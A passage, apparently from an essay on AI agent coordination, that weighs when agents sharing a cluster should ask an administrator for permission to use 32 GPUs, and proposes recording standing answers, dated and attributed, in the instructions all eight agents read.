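If an hour of waiting counted as much as an hour of work, then at 21 messages a day the agent should ask about the 32 GPUs only when *p* is between roughly 20% and 95%, and at 28 it shouldn't ask at all. Waiting usually does less harm than that, so these limits are too strict, but they show how quickly asking stops being worthwhile as the number of messages grows. An agent can't work this out from its own log, but a shared channel that shows how many questions are waiting would let each agent see the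 load before adding to it.

Agents can also ask for rules that cover more than one occasion. Answering "How many GPUs may an agent use when nobody is waiting?" takes the administrator no longer than answering a question about this weekend. If the answer is added to the instructions that all eight agents read and applies for 40 weekends, a quarter of an hour spent answering comes to about 22 seconds per weekend. The entry should include the date and the name of whoever answered, so that a later agent can tell when the rule may be out of date and whom to ask.
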